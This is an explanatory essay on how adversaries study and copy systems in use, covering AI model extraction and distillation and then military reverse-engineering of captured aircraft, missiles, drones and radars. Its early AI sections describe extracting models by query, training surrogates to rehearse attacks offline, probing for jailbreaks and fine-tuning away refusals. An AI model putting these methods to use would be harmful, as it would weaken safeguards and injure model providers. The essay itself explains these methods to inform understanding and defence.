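# How adversaries learn from and copy AI systems in use

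## What an adversary can learn from a system in use

Opponents can study any machine or program that its owner puts to use. They can watch it work, send it inputs and record what comes back, or get hold of it and take it apart. Some want to defeat the system, some want one of their own, and others only want to know how good it is. Armed forces have long studied one another's aircraft, missiles and radars this way. Companies, states and researchers now do the same with artificial intelligence (AI) models.

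A captured drone is one example. On July 6, 2026, Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian specialists found a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, inside such drones, but no antenna for contact with an operator. Ukrainian officials said that the computer in the drone that struck the city had no encryption. This let the specialists look at the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and at code that, they said, showed what kinds of target it would attack. The newspaper's reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other drones, which is independent evidence for the hardware, but only the Ukrainian account describes what the code contained.

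An adversary can learn from a hosted chatbot by opening an account and collecting its answers, without breaking into the computer that runs it. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an approximation of the prompts that rival laboratories sent in order to copy Claude. It asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. On its own, the request looks like ordinary office work. Anthropic recognised its purpose only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

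### How an AI model works and where it runs

These models are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations. The arrangement of these operations is called the architecture. The operations use a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine what the model does. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the developer saves the weights in a file. Anyone who has that file and knows the architecture can run the model and alter it.

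Developers usually train a language model in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes pre-training as the stage in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to particular tasks with more specific data. Developers also use this later training to make the model refuse harmful requests. Because the same weights encode both the refusals and the model's other behaviour, a person who controls the weights can fine-tune the model again and remove the refusals.

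A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities: if zᵢ is the logit of token i, then the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then picks a token, often by a random draw with these odds, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Adding the same amount to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a full list of probabilities reveals the gaps between logits but not their absolute level.

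How much of this calculation an outsider sees depends on the application programming interface (API), through which customers' programs send queries to a hosted model and receive answers. Some interfaces return only text, while others also return probabilities. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) assumes an attacker who sees the text and the probability of its tokens but has no access to the weights or the training data. In the three-token example, someone who sees only the text learns that the model chose the first token, while someone who also sees the probabilities learns from a single query how close the second one came.

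The developer also chooses where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's own servers, the weights stay there, and the operator can log each query and limit or close an account. If it runs on a phone or a drone, the weights must be stored on the device so that the model can work without a connection. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies such devices as a particular concern because an adversary may have physical access to them. Some developers publish the weights, which gives every user direct access to them.

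### Levels of access and aims

An adversary can watch a system from outside without any contact with it. The Zaporizhzhia drones provided evidence of how they worked before anyone opened one. Meduza reports that a group of about six flew without transmitting any radio signals, which helped to persuade Ukrainian experts that no operator was steering them. Weapons can also find their targets by passive observation. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) lists parts of a passive radar seeker that Russia has begun to fit to its Geran-2 drones. The seeker emits nothing itself and homes in on signals from Ukrainian air-defence radars. Ukraine learned of it by taking recovered weapons apart.

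An adversary who can send inputs to a system no longer has to wait for it to do something informative. Vassilev and colleagues call this query access, the ability to query a trained model and obtain its predictions or generated text. The API is the obvious route, but MITRE, a US research organisation that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI, also includes in *AI Model Access* the use of a product that contains a model and access to the physical surroundings from which a system collects its data. On that view, someone who puts a decoy fuel tank in front of a drone's camera is also sending an input.

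An adversary can learn the most by possessing the machine or the weights. MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* describes an adversary who knows a model's complete architecture and parameters and can prepare and test attacks offline, where the owner has little chance of noticing. Having the machine does not always give an adversary this access. If the owner has encrypted the weights well, the adversary may have to rely on sending inputs and measuring side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as power consumption or electromagnetic emissions.

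An adversary with any kind of access may want to counter the system, copy it, or judge how good it is. The table gives one example of each combination of access and aim.

| | To counter it | To copy it | To judge how good it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Watching from outside** | A drone's passive seeker homes in on the signals of an air-defence radar | A developer trains a model on chatbot answers that other people have posted online | Observers note that attacking drones send no radio signals and infer that they fly without an operator |
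| **Sending inputs** | A user tries many phrasings until one gets past a chatbot's refusals | A laboratory collects a hosted model's answers and trains its own model on them | A competitor puts a fixed set of test questions to a hosted model and marks the answers |
| **Possessing the machine or the weights** | Specialists read a captured drone's code to find out which objects it attacks, so that defenders can disguise them | A thief duplicates a file of weights and runs the model | Investigators identify the computer inside a recovered missile and estimate what software it could run |

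Evidence for one aim can be weak evidence for another. The missile in the last cell is the Russian S-71 Monochrome. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine found that it contains the same type of Nvidia module as the drones, but concluded only that the part may indicate the use of AI. A component shows what a weapon could compute but is little evidence of how well it does so. Test questions measure how well a system performs without revealing how it works.

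### Extraction, distillation and probing

Model extraction, in the broad sense, is any method of using access to a model to recover its weights or reproduce its behaviour. Specialists define the term differently, so a claim that someone has "extracted" a model is hard to interpret without knowing what they obtained. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues confines the term to attacks that obtain details of the architecture or the parameters. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes a functional copy that an adversary trains offline on the target's answers. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) excludes stealing the model file itself, which it classes as direct theft. Zhao and colleagues use the broadest definition of the four, which includes recovering training data and the hidden instructions that guide a chatbot.

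The most useful distinction is between recovering a model's parameters and reproducing its behaviour, which is how *JudgeStealer* (2026) divides extraction from large language models. An attacker who recovers parameters has some of the target's actual numbers, while one who reproduces behaviour has a model that gives similar answers using different numbers, and possibly a different size and design. Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to recover all the parameters of a model with billions of them, though an attacker may still obtain some. Most attackers who copy large models from their answers therefore copy behaviour.

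Zhao and colleagues describe a three-step procedure. The adversary writes queries that exercise the abilities it wants to copy, sends them and records the answers, and then trains a model to give the same answers to the same queries. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* lists the requirements: a target that accepts queries, a way to write valid inputs, enough queries for the complexity of the task, answers specific enough to learn from, and computing power for the training. The adversary does not need to know the target's architecture and does not always need a stock of realistic inputs. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes "data-free" methods, in which a program invents the queries and uses the target's replies to improve the next batch.

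Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes it as a common technique with legitimate uses, and Google sells tools for it. Anthropic notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is over permission. Google's terms of service forbid unauthorised distillation of its Gemini models, and CyberScoop reports that US security agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models this way on an industrial scale. Providers have trouble telling permitted from forbidden distillation by looking at queries, partly because the training procedure can be identical in both cases.

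Security researchers often call any copy of this kind a surrogate. The term is more helpful in a narrower sense, for a copy built mainly as a stand-in for studying or attacking the target offline. A surrogate in this sense only needs to resemble the target, mistakes included, where it matters for the attack, while a student sold as a product needs to be good at its job.

Behavioural probing means sending chosen inputs to a system to learn how it responds, where it fails and what it refuses. Adversaries can use what they learn without copying the system. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* describes adversaries who use a model's API to find topics on which it makes things up, or jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past its refusals. They then use these against other companies' applications that rely on the same model.

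These activities overlap because the same answers can serve all of them. Suppose a stranger sends a hosted model 10,000 programming problems with known solutions and keeps the replies. Marking the replies shows how good the model is, and sorting the failures and refusals by type shows where it is weak. Training on the correct replies produces a student model. The stranger can then use the student as a surrogate, running millions of trial attacks on it without querying the target, and try only the most promising ones on the target itself. Vassilev and colleagues observe that, for this reason, extraction is often a step towards other attacks. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) also names the reuse of a stolen model and its exploitation in further attacks. In the terms of the table, a person who began with the ability to send inputs now has an approximation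 of the model.

One collection of queries will not serve every purpose equally well. A fair test needs questions that the model has not seen in training. Training a good student model needs breadth and volume, and a search for weaknesses needs unusual inputs that an ordinary customer would never send. But the provider sees only the queries, so it cannot tell from an innocent-looking set of programming problems which of these uses the customer intends, and the customer may not decide until later.

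### Cheap duplication and changeable targets

Software is easier to copy than captured hardware. A state that takes apart an enemy missile and fully understands it still needs factories, materials and skilled workers to build another. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them in the time it takes to transfer the file. Running the copy still requires chips and electricity, in large amounts for the largest models, but nobody has to repeat the training.

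This near-zero cost applies to copying the file. Training a student model on another model's answers costs money for queries and computing power. Google Threat Intelligence Group and Anthropic both describe distillation as much cheaper than independent development. Both companies sell the models that others are copying, and neither gives a figure, so it is safer to conclude that distillation is cheaper than that it is much cheaper. Once the student is trained, its weights are also a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

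Exact duplication also makes a system easier to counter. Drones with the same software and weights have the same flaws, unlike aircraft of the same type, which differ in wear and repair. MITRE notes that many products share vulnerabilities because they depend on a few large hosted models that are too expensive for most companies to train. An input that defeats one product may also defeat others built on the same model.

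The other difference, which favours the owner, is that a developer can replace a hosted model for every customer at once, starting with their next query. It can also add a filter overnight or block a suspect account. An opponent who has spent months learning what the old model refuses may find that this knowledge no longer applies. Armed forces can modify a radar or a missile after the enemy has captured one, but they have to reach every unit in service to do it.

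Replacing a model does not necessarily stop a determined copier. When Anthropic released a new model during what it describes as a copying campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A copier can also still use the answers it has already collected, and a student model trained on them keeps working after the teacher model is withdrawn. If a developer has published a model's weights, or lost a device that stores them unencrypted, anyone who has the weights can keep running and modifying that version after the developer replaces it.

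## What armed forces have gained from captured equipment

Foreign materiel exploitation is the military practice of acquiring, testing and dismantling another state's equipment to counter or copy it. The National Interest's *Russia and America Have Been Stealing Each Other's Weapons for Years* (2025) gives two examples from the war in Ukraine. In April 2023 a truck carrying a captured Russian T-90 tank broke down in Louisiana, and Pentagon officials later confirmed that the tank was on its way to Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army test centre. In December 2024 Russian social media accounts reported that an American M1 Abrams tank was going to the research facility at Uralvagonzavod, a Russian tank manufacturer.

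### From recovery to use

Armed forces first have to recover the equipment, which is often in poor condition. In November 1942 the US Navy, the US Army Air Forces and the Royal Australian Air Force set up a Technical Air Intelligence Unit in Brisbane to recover Japanese aircraft, and the Allies later formed three more elsewhere in the Pacific and Asia. Most Japanese aircraft fell into the sea. Local men cut paths through the forest with machetes to reach some of the others, and carried the engines out on cradles woven from tree bark. Allied soldiers also stripped the wrecks for souvenirs, and the units never managed to stop them.

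States that are not at war with an adversary get its equipment by buying it, collecting what others abandon or receiving it from defectors. According to The National Interest, the CIA tried for more than a decade to obtain a Soviet T-72 tank before a Romanian arms dealer sold one as scrap metal in 1987. A year later, American crews flew 500 miles at night to collect a damaged Soviet-made Mi-25 helicopter that Libyan forces had left behind in a border war with Chad.

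Specialists then test the object. They may already have learned something by observing it in use, for example by recording its radar signals, but a working machine lets them measure its limits directly. The Brisbane unit assembled a flyable Nakajima Ki-43 fighter from the parts of five aircraft and flew it in mock combat against a Spitfire V. The Japanese aircraft performed better below 20,000 feet, which gave Spitfire pilots a reason to fight higher up. When a machine is too badly damaged to fly, engineers can still run parts of it on a test stand. In July 1944 analysts at Wright Field in Ohio fired an engine they had rebuilt from the wreckage of German V-1 flying bombs.

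Armed forces usually test captured equipment before dismantling it, because it may not work again afterwards. Dismantling reveals the materials, dimensions and workmanship, and sometimes the state of the enemy's economy. The Allies set up a team, JAPLATE, that collected 6,336 manufacturers' name plates or their details from Japanese equipment and used them to study who was producing what.

Armed forces can use what they learn from captured equipment to develop a countermeasure, which may be as simple as a page of instructions for pilots. They can also copy the equipment, but engineers must first produce drawings from it.

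Wright Field's wartime work grew into a permanent organisation, the Air Technical Intelligence Center, which the US Air Force founded there in 1951. Its staff examined a crashed Soviet MiG-15 from the Korean War that year. The Foreign Technology Division, which replaced the center in 1961, tested Soviet fighters in Nevada. One was a MiG-21 that an Iraqi pilot had flown to Israel in 1966 and Israel then lent to the United States. The flights were dangerous, and an Air Force general died in a MiG-23 in 1984. The organisation is now the National Air and Space Intelligence Center and has about 4,100 staff at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base.

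### Two aircraft that the United States learned to counter

The Mitsubishi A6M Zero was the Japanese navy's main fighter. Horodyski attributes its agility and its range of more than 1,900 miles to its lack of pilot armour and self-sealing fuel tanks, which American and European designers considered basic. Lane (2011) describes in *Debunking the myth* how the US Navy acquired a nearly new Zero. On 4 June 1942, ground fire hit the plane during a raid on Dutch Harbor in Alaska, and it lost oil pressure. Its pilot, 19-year-old Tadayoshi Koga, died trying to land on nearby Akutan Island.

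An American patrol found the aircraft about five weeks later. Navy mechanics repaired it in San Diego, and test pilots began flying it in September. They found that the ailerons, the wing surfaces that make an aircraft roll, became very stiff above about 200 knots, and that the Zero rolled more slowly to the right than to the left. Its engine also cut out when the pilot pushed the nose down sharply, because the carburettor stopped feeding fuel. An American pilot with a Zero behind him could therefore dive away and roll to the right at high speed. Investigators could see the missing armour in the wrecks they already had from the attack on Pearl Harbor, but they needed a flying aircraft to measure how it handled.

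The Akutan Zero did not prompt the design of the Grumman F6F Hellcat, the fighter that later defeated the Zero. The Navy had ordered the Hellcat in June 1941 and chose its 18-cylinder engine in April 1942, after reports of combat with other Zeros. The first prototype flew on 26 June 1942, before anyone had found the Akutan Zero. A Military.com article, *How the US Military Ended Japanese Air Dominance*, is therefore wrong to state that Grumman began designing the Hellcat, with a new 18-cylinder engine, after the Navy sent it intelligence from the captured aircraft. Smithsonian Magazine's *In one mission in October 1944 two F6F Hellcats shot down* describes the Hellcat as an intended improvement on Grumman's earlier Wildcat, which had struggled against the Zero. Tests of the captured aircraft may have affected later details of the Hellcat, but their clear contribution was to tactics.

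Access to a Soviet MiG-25 corrected a mistaken Western estimate of the aircraft. Western analysts had photographs showing its large wings and engine intakes, and in the early 1970s Israeli radar tracked one over the Sinai at about three times the speed of sound. Many concluded that it was a light, agile fighter with a long range. On 6 September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, flew one to Hakodate in Japan and asked for asylum in the United States.

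Japanese and American specialists took the MiG-25 apart. Its builders had used mostly steel, with little titanium, and it needed its large wings to lift its weight. The engines burned fuel so fast that the aircraft's range was short, and flying at the speeds that had alarmed analysts could ruin them. The radar was powerful but used vacuum tubes. The aircraft was a fast interceptor for use against bombers and could not turn as tightly as a modern fighter. The earlier measurements of its speed had been right, but analysts had drawn the wrong conclusions about the rest of the aircraft.

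The correction came too late to affect the American F-15 fighter, whose requirements the supposed threat had helped to shape. Japan returned the MiG-25 in crates that November. The Soviet Union knew what its opponents had seen, so it developed a version with a new radar and refitted many older aircraft. As a result, some of what the specialists had learned was soon out of date.

### Three copies

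The Soviet Tu-4 bomber is the best-known copy of a complex weapon. In 1944 three American B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, which was not then at war with Japan, interned the bombers. In 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to reproduce the aircraft as exactly as possible. Engineers dismantled one B-29, used another for flight training and kept the third for reference. The first Tu-4 flew in May 1947.

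Soviet engineers had to do new design work even to copy the American B-29 bomber. American manufacturers had specified sheet metal in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled it in metric sizes. Slightly thicker sheets would have made the bomber too heavy, and thinner ones might have made it too weak. Engineers recalculated the strength of the parts, and the mills learned to produce new thicknesses. The finished airframe weighed only about 1% more than the original. Tupolev's team changed the guns and could use a Soviet engine because Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence since the 1930s.

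The Tu-4 performed much like a B-29, and Soviet factories built more than 800. It gave the Soviet Union an aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb, probably years before its own designs would have. But the B-29 had first flown in 1942, and by the Korean War jet fighters were shooting such bombers down. Hundreds of Soviet factories also gained experience with new alloys, instruments and electronics, which was probably the longer-lasting benefit.

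The Soviet K-13 missile was a close copy of the American AIM-9B Sidewinder. On 24 September 1958, Taiwanese pilots fired Sidewinders at Chinese MiG-17s, and one lodged in a MiG without exploding. China passed it to the Soviet Union, which had its own version in service by about 1961. An engineer could work out much of the Sidewinder's design by looking at it. The missile steered towards heat with a small infrared detector and had few moving parts. Slotted wheels on its tail fins spun in the airstream and acted as gyroscopes, so the missile needed no electronics to keep it from rolling.

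The K-13 worked about as well as the Sidewinder it copied and had the same weaknesses. A pilot had to fire it from behind the target, at the hot exhaust, and the target could evade it with a hard turn. Ron Westrum, a historian of the Sidewinder, has written that Stig Wennerström, a Swedish officer who spied for Moscow, also gave the Soviets plans of the Sidewinder. If so, the K-13 is weaker evidence of what engineers can learn from a captured object alone.

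Iran had less success with the RQ-170 Sentinel, an American reconnaissance drone whose shape and surface make it hard to detect by radar. Iran obtained one nearly intact in December 2011. Its officials said they had taken control of it electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran displayed what it called a full-size copy in May 2014 and announced a test flight that November. It also developed a smaller version, the Saegheh, and fitted it with small guided weapons. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and Israeli officers said its design was largely based on the RQ-170.

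More than six years passed between the capture and the first well-documented operational flight of a derivative. Iran clearly reproduced the flying-wing shape, which is also visible in photographs, but no public evidence shows that it matched the original's sensors, engine or resistance to radar.

### The LUCAS drone

The United States has recently copied an Iranian weapon. The Shahed is a triangular, propeller-driven drone that carries an explosive charge to a programmed location and crashes into it. It was itself partly a copy. *Shahed-131 and 136*, a reference page by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the smaller Shahed-131 to Israel's Harpy drone and its engine to a British design. Iranian engineers then enlarged the Shahed-131 to make the Shahed-136, with an engine based on a German one. Analysts estimate that a Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000.

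In *U.S. Deploys Shahed-136 Clones To Middle East*, the defence news site TWZ quotes an unnamed US official on how the American version of the Shahed-136 drone began: "We took a look and reverse-engineered it." The official did not say when or where US forces had obtained the drone, so outsiders can't calculate how long it took to get from capture to copy. According to Techtime's *Israeli Concept, Iranian Drone, American Copy*, the Pentagon first wanted only a realistic target for air-defence crews to practise on. It gave a captured Shahed to SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, which produced a target drone called the FLM 136. The armed version, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), costs about $35,000.

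The Pentagon showed LUCAS publicly on 16 July 2025. Army Recognition's *US develops LUCAS kamikaze drone to surpass Iranian Shahed-136* reports that the drones displayed had gone from concept to readiness in as little as 18 months. In December US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, announced a unit of about two dozen troops to operate LUCAS drones. The unit launched them at Iran on 28 February 2026, the first time they were used in combat. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, later told reporters that the Americans had captured the Iranian design, "pulled the guts out" and sent it back to the United States, according to EurAsian Times' *U.S. “Indispensable” Drones Give Iran a Taste of Its Own Medicine* (2026).

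Sources disagree about which Shahed the SpektreWorks FLM 136 is based on. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. deploys its own Shahed drone derivative* (2025), repeating a report from another Ukrainian outlet, says it was an intact Shahed-131 and calls the SpektreWorks airframe the FLM-131. Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025), TWZ and CSIS say it was the Shahed-136, and Army Recognition considers "FLM 131" a common mislabelling. The FLM 136's published measurements don't closely match either Shahed. In the table, the figures for the Iranian drones come from CSIS, and those for the FLM 136 come from TWZ, Parsch's *SpektreWorks LUCAS* (2025) and Militarnyi's *LUCAS*.

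| | Shahed-131 | Shahed-136 | FLM 136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 2.6 m | 3.3–3.5 m | 3.0 m |
| **Wingspan** | 2.2 m | 2.5–3 m | 2.5 m |
| **Weight** | 135 kg | 200 kg | up to 81.5 kg |
| **Payload** | 10–20 kg | 20–50 kg | 18 kg |
| **Range** | 700–1,000 km | 1,000–2,500 km | about 650–800 km, depending on the source |

The FLM 136 is between the two in length, carries about as much as the smaller one and weighs much less than either. SpektreWorks has not published detailed specifications for LUCAS, so it may also differ from the target drone. The product's name and most reporting point to the Shahed-136, but the official TWZ quoted said only "an Iranian Shahed".

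Accounts also differ on how closely LUCAS copies the Shahed. The official said that it "pretty much follows the Shahed design", and Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026) calls it a near-copy. Analysts cited by The New Voice of Ukraine say it borrows only selected parts of the fuselage and some subsystems. Both descriptions can be roughly right, because the two drones have the same shape and purpose but much of the equipment inside is different. LUCAS has interchangeable payloads and can exchange data with other drones in flight. According to Militarnyi, some carry satellite antennas that let an operator watch live video and choose a new target after launch. The basic Shahed-136 can only strike a fixed point chosen beforehand.

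LUCAS, which FlightGlobal calls a more capable version of the Shahed-136, does have more capable communications. But if it performs like the FLM 136, it carries less than half the weight of the Shahed-136's usual warhead and flies little more than a third as far.

Little is known about how well LUCAS worked in combat. *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* (Altman, 2026) noted on the first day that US officials had not disclosed how many drones they had launched, what the drones had hit or with what effect. Cooper called the weapon indispensable, but he was responsible for using it. *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported on 17 March that the Pentagon planned to mass-produce it, which is better evidence that the military was satisfied.

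At least one LUCAS apparently failed. By 2 March a video online showed Iraqis with a nearly intact drone in the desert. NDTV's *Did US Kamikaze Drone Fail Mission?* was cautious about identifying it. The Open Source Munitions Portal (OSMP, 2026) identified a LUCAS in an image of the same date and pointed out what looked like a Starlink satellite antenna attached by a cable. No public evidence shows that Iran obtained this drone. If it did, its engineers would have learned little from the airframe, but the American communications equipment would have been new to them.

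Iran may have had other opportunities. *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (DeCamp, 2026) reports an Iranian claim to have shot down a LUCAS drone over Bandar Abbas on 25 October, after another in July. Iranian state television published a photograph of what it said was the wreckage, but the United States had not confirmed the loss. The same broadcaster, Press TV, reported another shootdown on 23 November in *Iranian Army shoots down US LUCAS drone over Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

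### Why some copies succeeded

Simple designs have been the easiest to copy. The Shahed uses many commercial parts, and Army Recognition lists more than ten countries where similar drones have reportedly appeared. The United States had earlier copied the V-1, another cheap one-way weapon. American engineers had a complete V-1 by 8 September 1944, less than two months after reconstructing its engine, and industry later built more than a thousand. Neither weapon was advanced, so these cases don't resolve scholars' disagreement about whether advanced weapons in general have become harder to imitate.

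What a country gains from captured equipment depends as much on its own industry as on the equipment. The Soviet Union could fit its copy of the B-29 with a Soviet engine, while Iran had no comparable industrial base for building a stealth drone. Defense One reports that sanctions have forced Iran to smuggle in navigation components such as gyroscopes even for its own Shahed drone factories.

The Geran, Russia's version of Iran's Shahed drone, shows that copying a weapon takes a lot of manufacturing work even with the designer's help. In late 2022 Russia agreed to pay Iran $1.75 billion for the right to produce the drone, according to a CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar and Nicole Errera (2026). The first factory began by assembling Iranian components. A second factory replaced the Iranian engine with Chinese copies of the same German design, the flight controller with a Russian one, and the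 airframe's honeycomb lining with foam. Defense One cites an estimate that the first factory was producing about 18,540 drones a year by mid-2025, against a goal of 25,000.

The United States has the necessary skills but still had to build up production. In November 2026, the company Machina won a $9 million contract to prove that its robots could make LUCAS drones at remote sites (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*).

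A captured object also does not contain all the knowledge that went into making it. Engineers can measure a part without learning how its makers heated the metal, how much variation they allowed or which alternatives had failed. The theory behind a design may be more useful than an example of it. In 1971 the Foreign Technology Division translated a work by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev on how edges scatter radio waves. American engineers used his equations to calculate which shapes would reflect little radar energy, and this became a foundation of stealth aircraft. Iran could study the shape of the RQ-170 it captured, but the drone did not contain the calculations that had produced that shape.

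A captured specimen also does not include what its owner learns later, so even a perfect copy of a Geran drone recovered in 2022 would lack Russia's later changes. Bondar and Errera argue that Russia's main advantage with the Geran is how quickly it revises the drone, in cycles of weeks rather than years. In November 2023 one flew with a mobile-phone modem and a power bank in a plastic box taped to its tail. Engineers turned the experiments that worked into standard equipment and dropped the rest. They also fitted successive satellite-navigation antennas to resist Ukrainian jamming, though a Ukrainian Air Force official said jamming could still stop nearly half the drones in some night attacks in early 2026.

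## Learning a radar's behaviour from outside, and hiding it

A large radar deep inside another country is much harder to capture than a drone, but it has to transmit to work, so opponents can study it from a distance. A radar sends out short pulses of radio energy and times the echoes. An object at distance R returns an echo after 2R/c seconds, where c is the speed of light, so an echo that takes one millisecond comes from 150 km away. The pulses also reach anyone with a receiver in their path. Electronic intelligence (ELINT) is intelligence drawn from non-communications signals like these.

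### What passive listening reveals

*Engineering in the CIA*, Poteat's memoir of his work as an engineer at the agency, lists what ELINT could provide in the late 1950s: a radar's approximate location, its frequency, and the rate and width of its pulses. Analysts could estimate some of the radar's abilities from these. A radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second, for example, has one millisecond to receive each echo before the next pulse, so it can measure distances without ambiguity only up to 150 km. A simple radar whose pulses last one microsecond can't separate two aircraft if their distances from it differ by less than 150 metres. Poteat thought such estimates were neither accurate nor certain.

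Most Soviet radars were also beyond the horizon. Poteat remembered that a receiver at Cape Canaveral had once picked up a radar nearly a thousand miles beyond the horizon because its signal had bounced off a missile in flight. So the CIA set up a station in northern Iran that pointed its antennas at Soviet missiles during test flights and recorded the radar signals they reflected. It then used the moon in the same way to find Tall King, a powerful new Soviet early-warning radar. Engineers attached sensitive receivers to a 60-foot antenna in New Jersey and aimed it at the moon. As the Earth and moon moved, a great many Tall King sites came into view, one at a time.

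Measuring a radar's power took special flights. An article in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1968) describes the first serious attempt, made in 1958 on a Soviet radar called Bar Lock. Analysts working largely from photographs had estimated that each of its five transmitters produced as much as 5 megawatts. An aircraft with measuring equipment flew through the air corridors to Berlin and recorded somewhat less than 1 megawatt. The equipment was crude, but other sources later confirmed the result. In later projects, some of which took more than 40 missions, aircraft crossed a radar's beam at many angles to map its shape. Poteat reports that analysts had, by contrast, greatly underestimated how well Soviet radars covered low altitudes, which led the US Strategic Air Command to plan for its bombers to fly much lower in a war.

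These measurements describe what a radar sends out. The standard radar equation shows what is still missing. The power of the echo that returns to the radar is

Pᵣ = Pₜ G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴),

where Pₜ is the transmitted power, G is how strongly the antenna concentrates it, λ is the wavelength and R is the distance to the target. The last term, σ, is the target's radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how strongly it reflects the signal. An outsider who has measured the transmissions can calculate the strength of the echo from any aircraft at any distance. But the calculation does not show how weak an echo the receiver can pick out from background noise, or whether the person watching the screen will notice it. The receiver gives off almost no signal of its own, and an operator's skill gives off none.

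### PALLADIUM

The CIA needed the missing information for Oxcart, a very fast reconnaissance aircraft it was developing to replace the U-2. Oxcart's designers had chosen its shape and some of its materials to keep its radar echo small. How small the echo needed to be depended on the Soviet receivers and their operators.

Americans had already tried provoking a reaction and listening for it. Poteat (2014), in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, describes an RB-47 aircraft over the Sea of Japan that abruptly descended 5,000 feet and climbed back. A US National Security Agency (NSA) listening site heard the Soviets report the change in altitude. Poteat took this as evidence that the Tall King radar could measure altitude, although another radar nearby could have supplied the figure.

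PALLADIUM, a CIA project of the 1960s, replaced the real aircraft with a false one. The equipment received a pulse from the Soviet radar, held it in a variable delay line and transmitted it back, so that it looked like an echo. The length of the delay set the false aircraft's apparent distance. An extra 100 microseconds moved it 15 km further away, and shortening the delay by 2 microseconds every second made it approach at 300 metres per second. The strength of the returned signal set the aircraft's apparent size. The team already knew the radar's power and coverage from the measurement flights, so it could calculate how strong an echo to send for an aircraft of any radar cross-section.

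The team then had to find out which of these false aircraft the operators could see. It found that it could monitor certain Soviet communication links and hear, in real time, when the operators detected and tracked a false aircraft. Each operation therefore had a CIA team to create the false aircraft, an NSA team to listen and a military team to support them. The teams worked from ground bases, ships and submarines.

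Changing the target's size locates the threshold of detection. In an invented example, the CIA team simulates an aircraft 200 km from a radar and presents each size ten times, while the NSA team counts the reports.

| Simulated cross-section | Times presented | Times operators report it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m² | 10 | 10 |
| 1 m² | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 m² | 10 | 5 |
| 0.25 m² | 10 | 1 |

If the threshold is the size that operators report half the time, it is 0.5 m² at 200 km. In the radar equation, the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the threshold for the same radar and crew should be about 0.03 m² at 100 km and about 8 m² at 400 km. To halve the distance at which this radar detects an aircraft, a designer must cut the aircraft's cross-section to a sixteenth.

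A threshold measured this way reflects the receiver and its crew combined, and the results do not show how much each contributes. Silence is also harder to interpret than a report, because the operators may have missed the target, seen it and said nothing, or reported it over a link that nobody was monitoring.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the CIA used PALLADIUM to study the radar of the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. A US destroyer waited off Havana with only its PALLADIUM antenna in the radar's line of sight, and created a false radar image of an American fighter approaching from Florida. This was meant to make the Soviet crews switch on their SA-2 radar. A submarine in Havana Bay would then surface briefly and release balloons carrying metal spheres of different sizes into the false aircraft's path. The smallest sphere the operators reported would show the size of the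 smallest aircraft they could track.

Cuban fighters took off to intercept the fake intruder, and the team kept it just ahead of them. One pilot radioed that he had it in sight and was about to fire, even though there was no aircraft there. The team then switched it off. The pilot's message shows why an intercepted report is imperfect evidence of what someone has detected.

Poteat writes that the team concluded from the operation that Soviet radars would detect and track Oxcart as soon as it came over the horizon, and that their operators were proficient. The results also gave designers a target for the cross-section of later stealth aircraft. Poteat ran the work himself and his memoirs do not give the measured thresholds, so readers have to trust his account of how precise the method was.

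### Reconstructing the "Yo-Yo"

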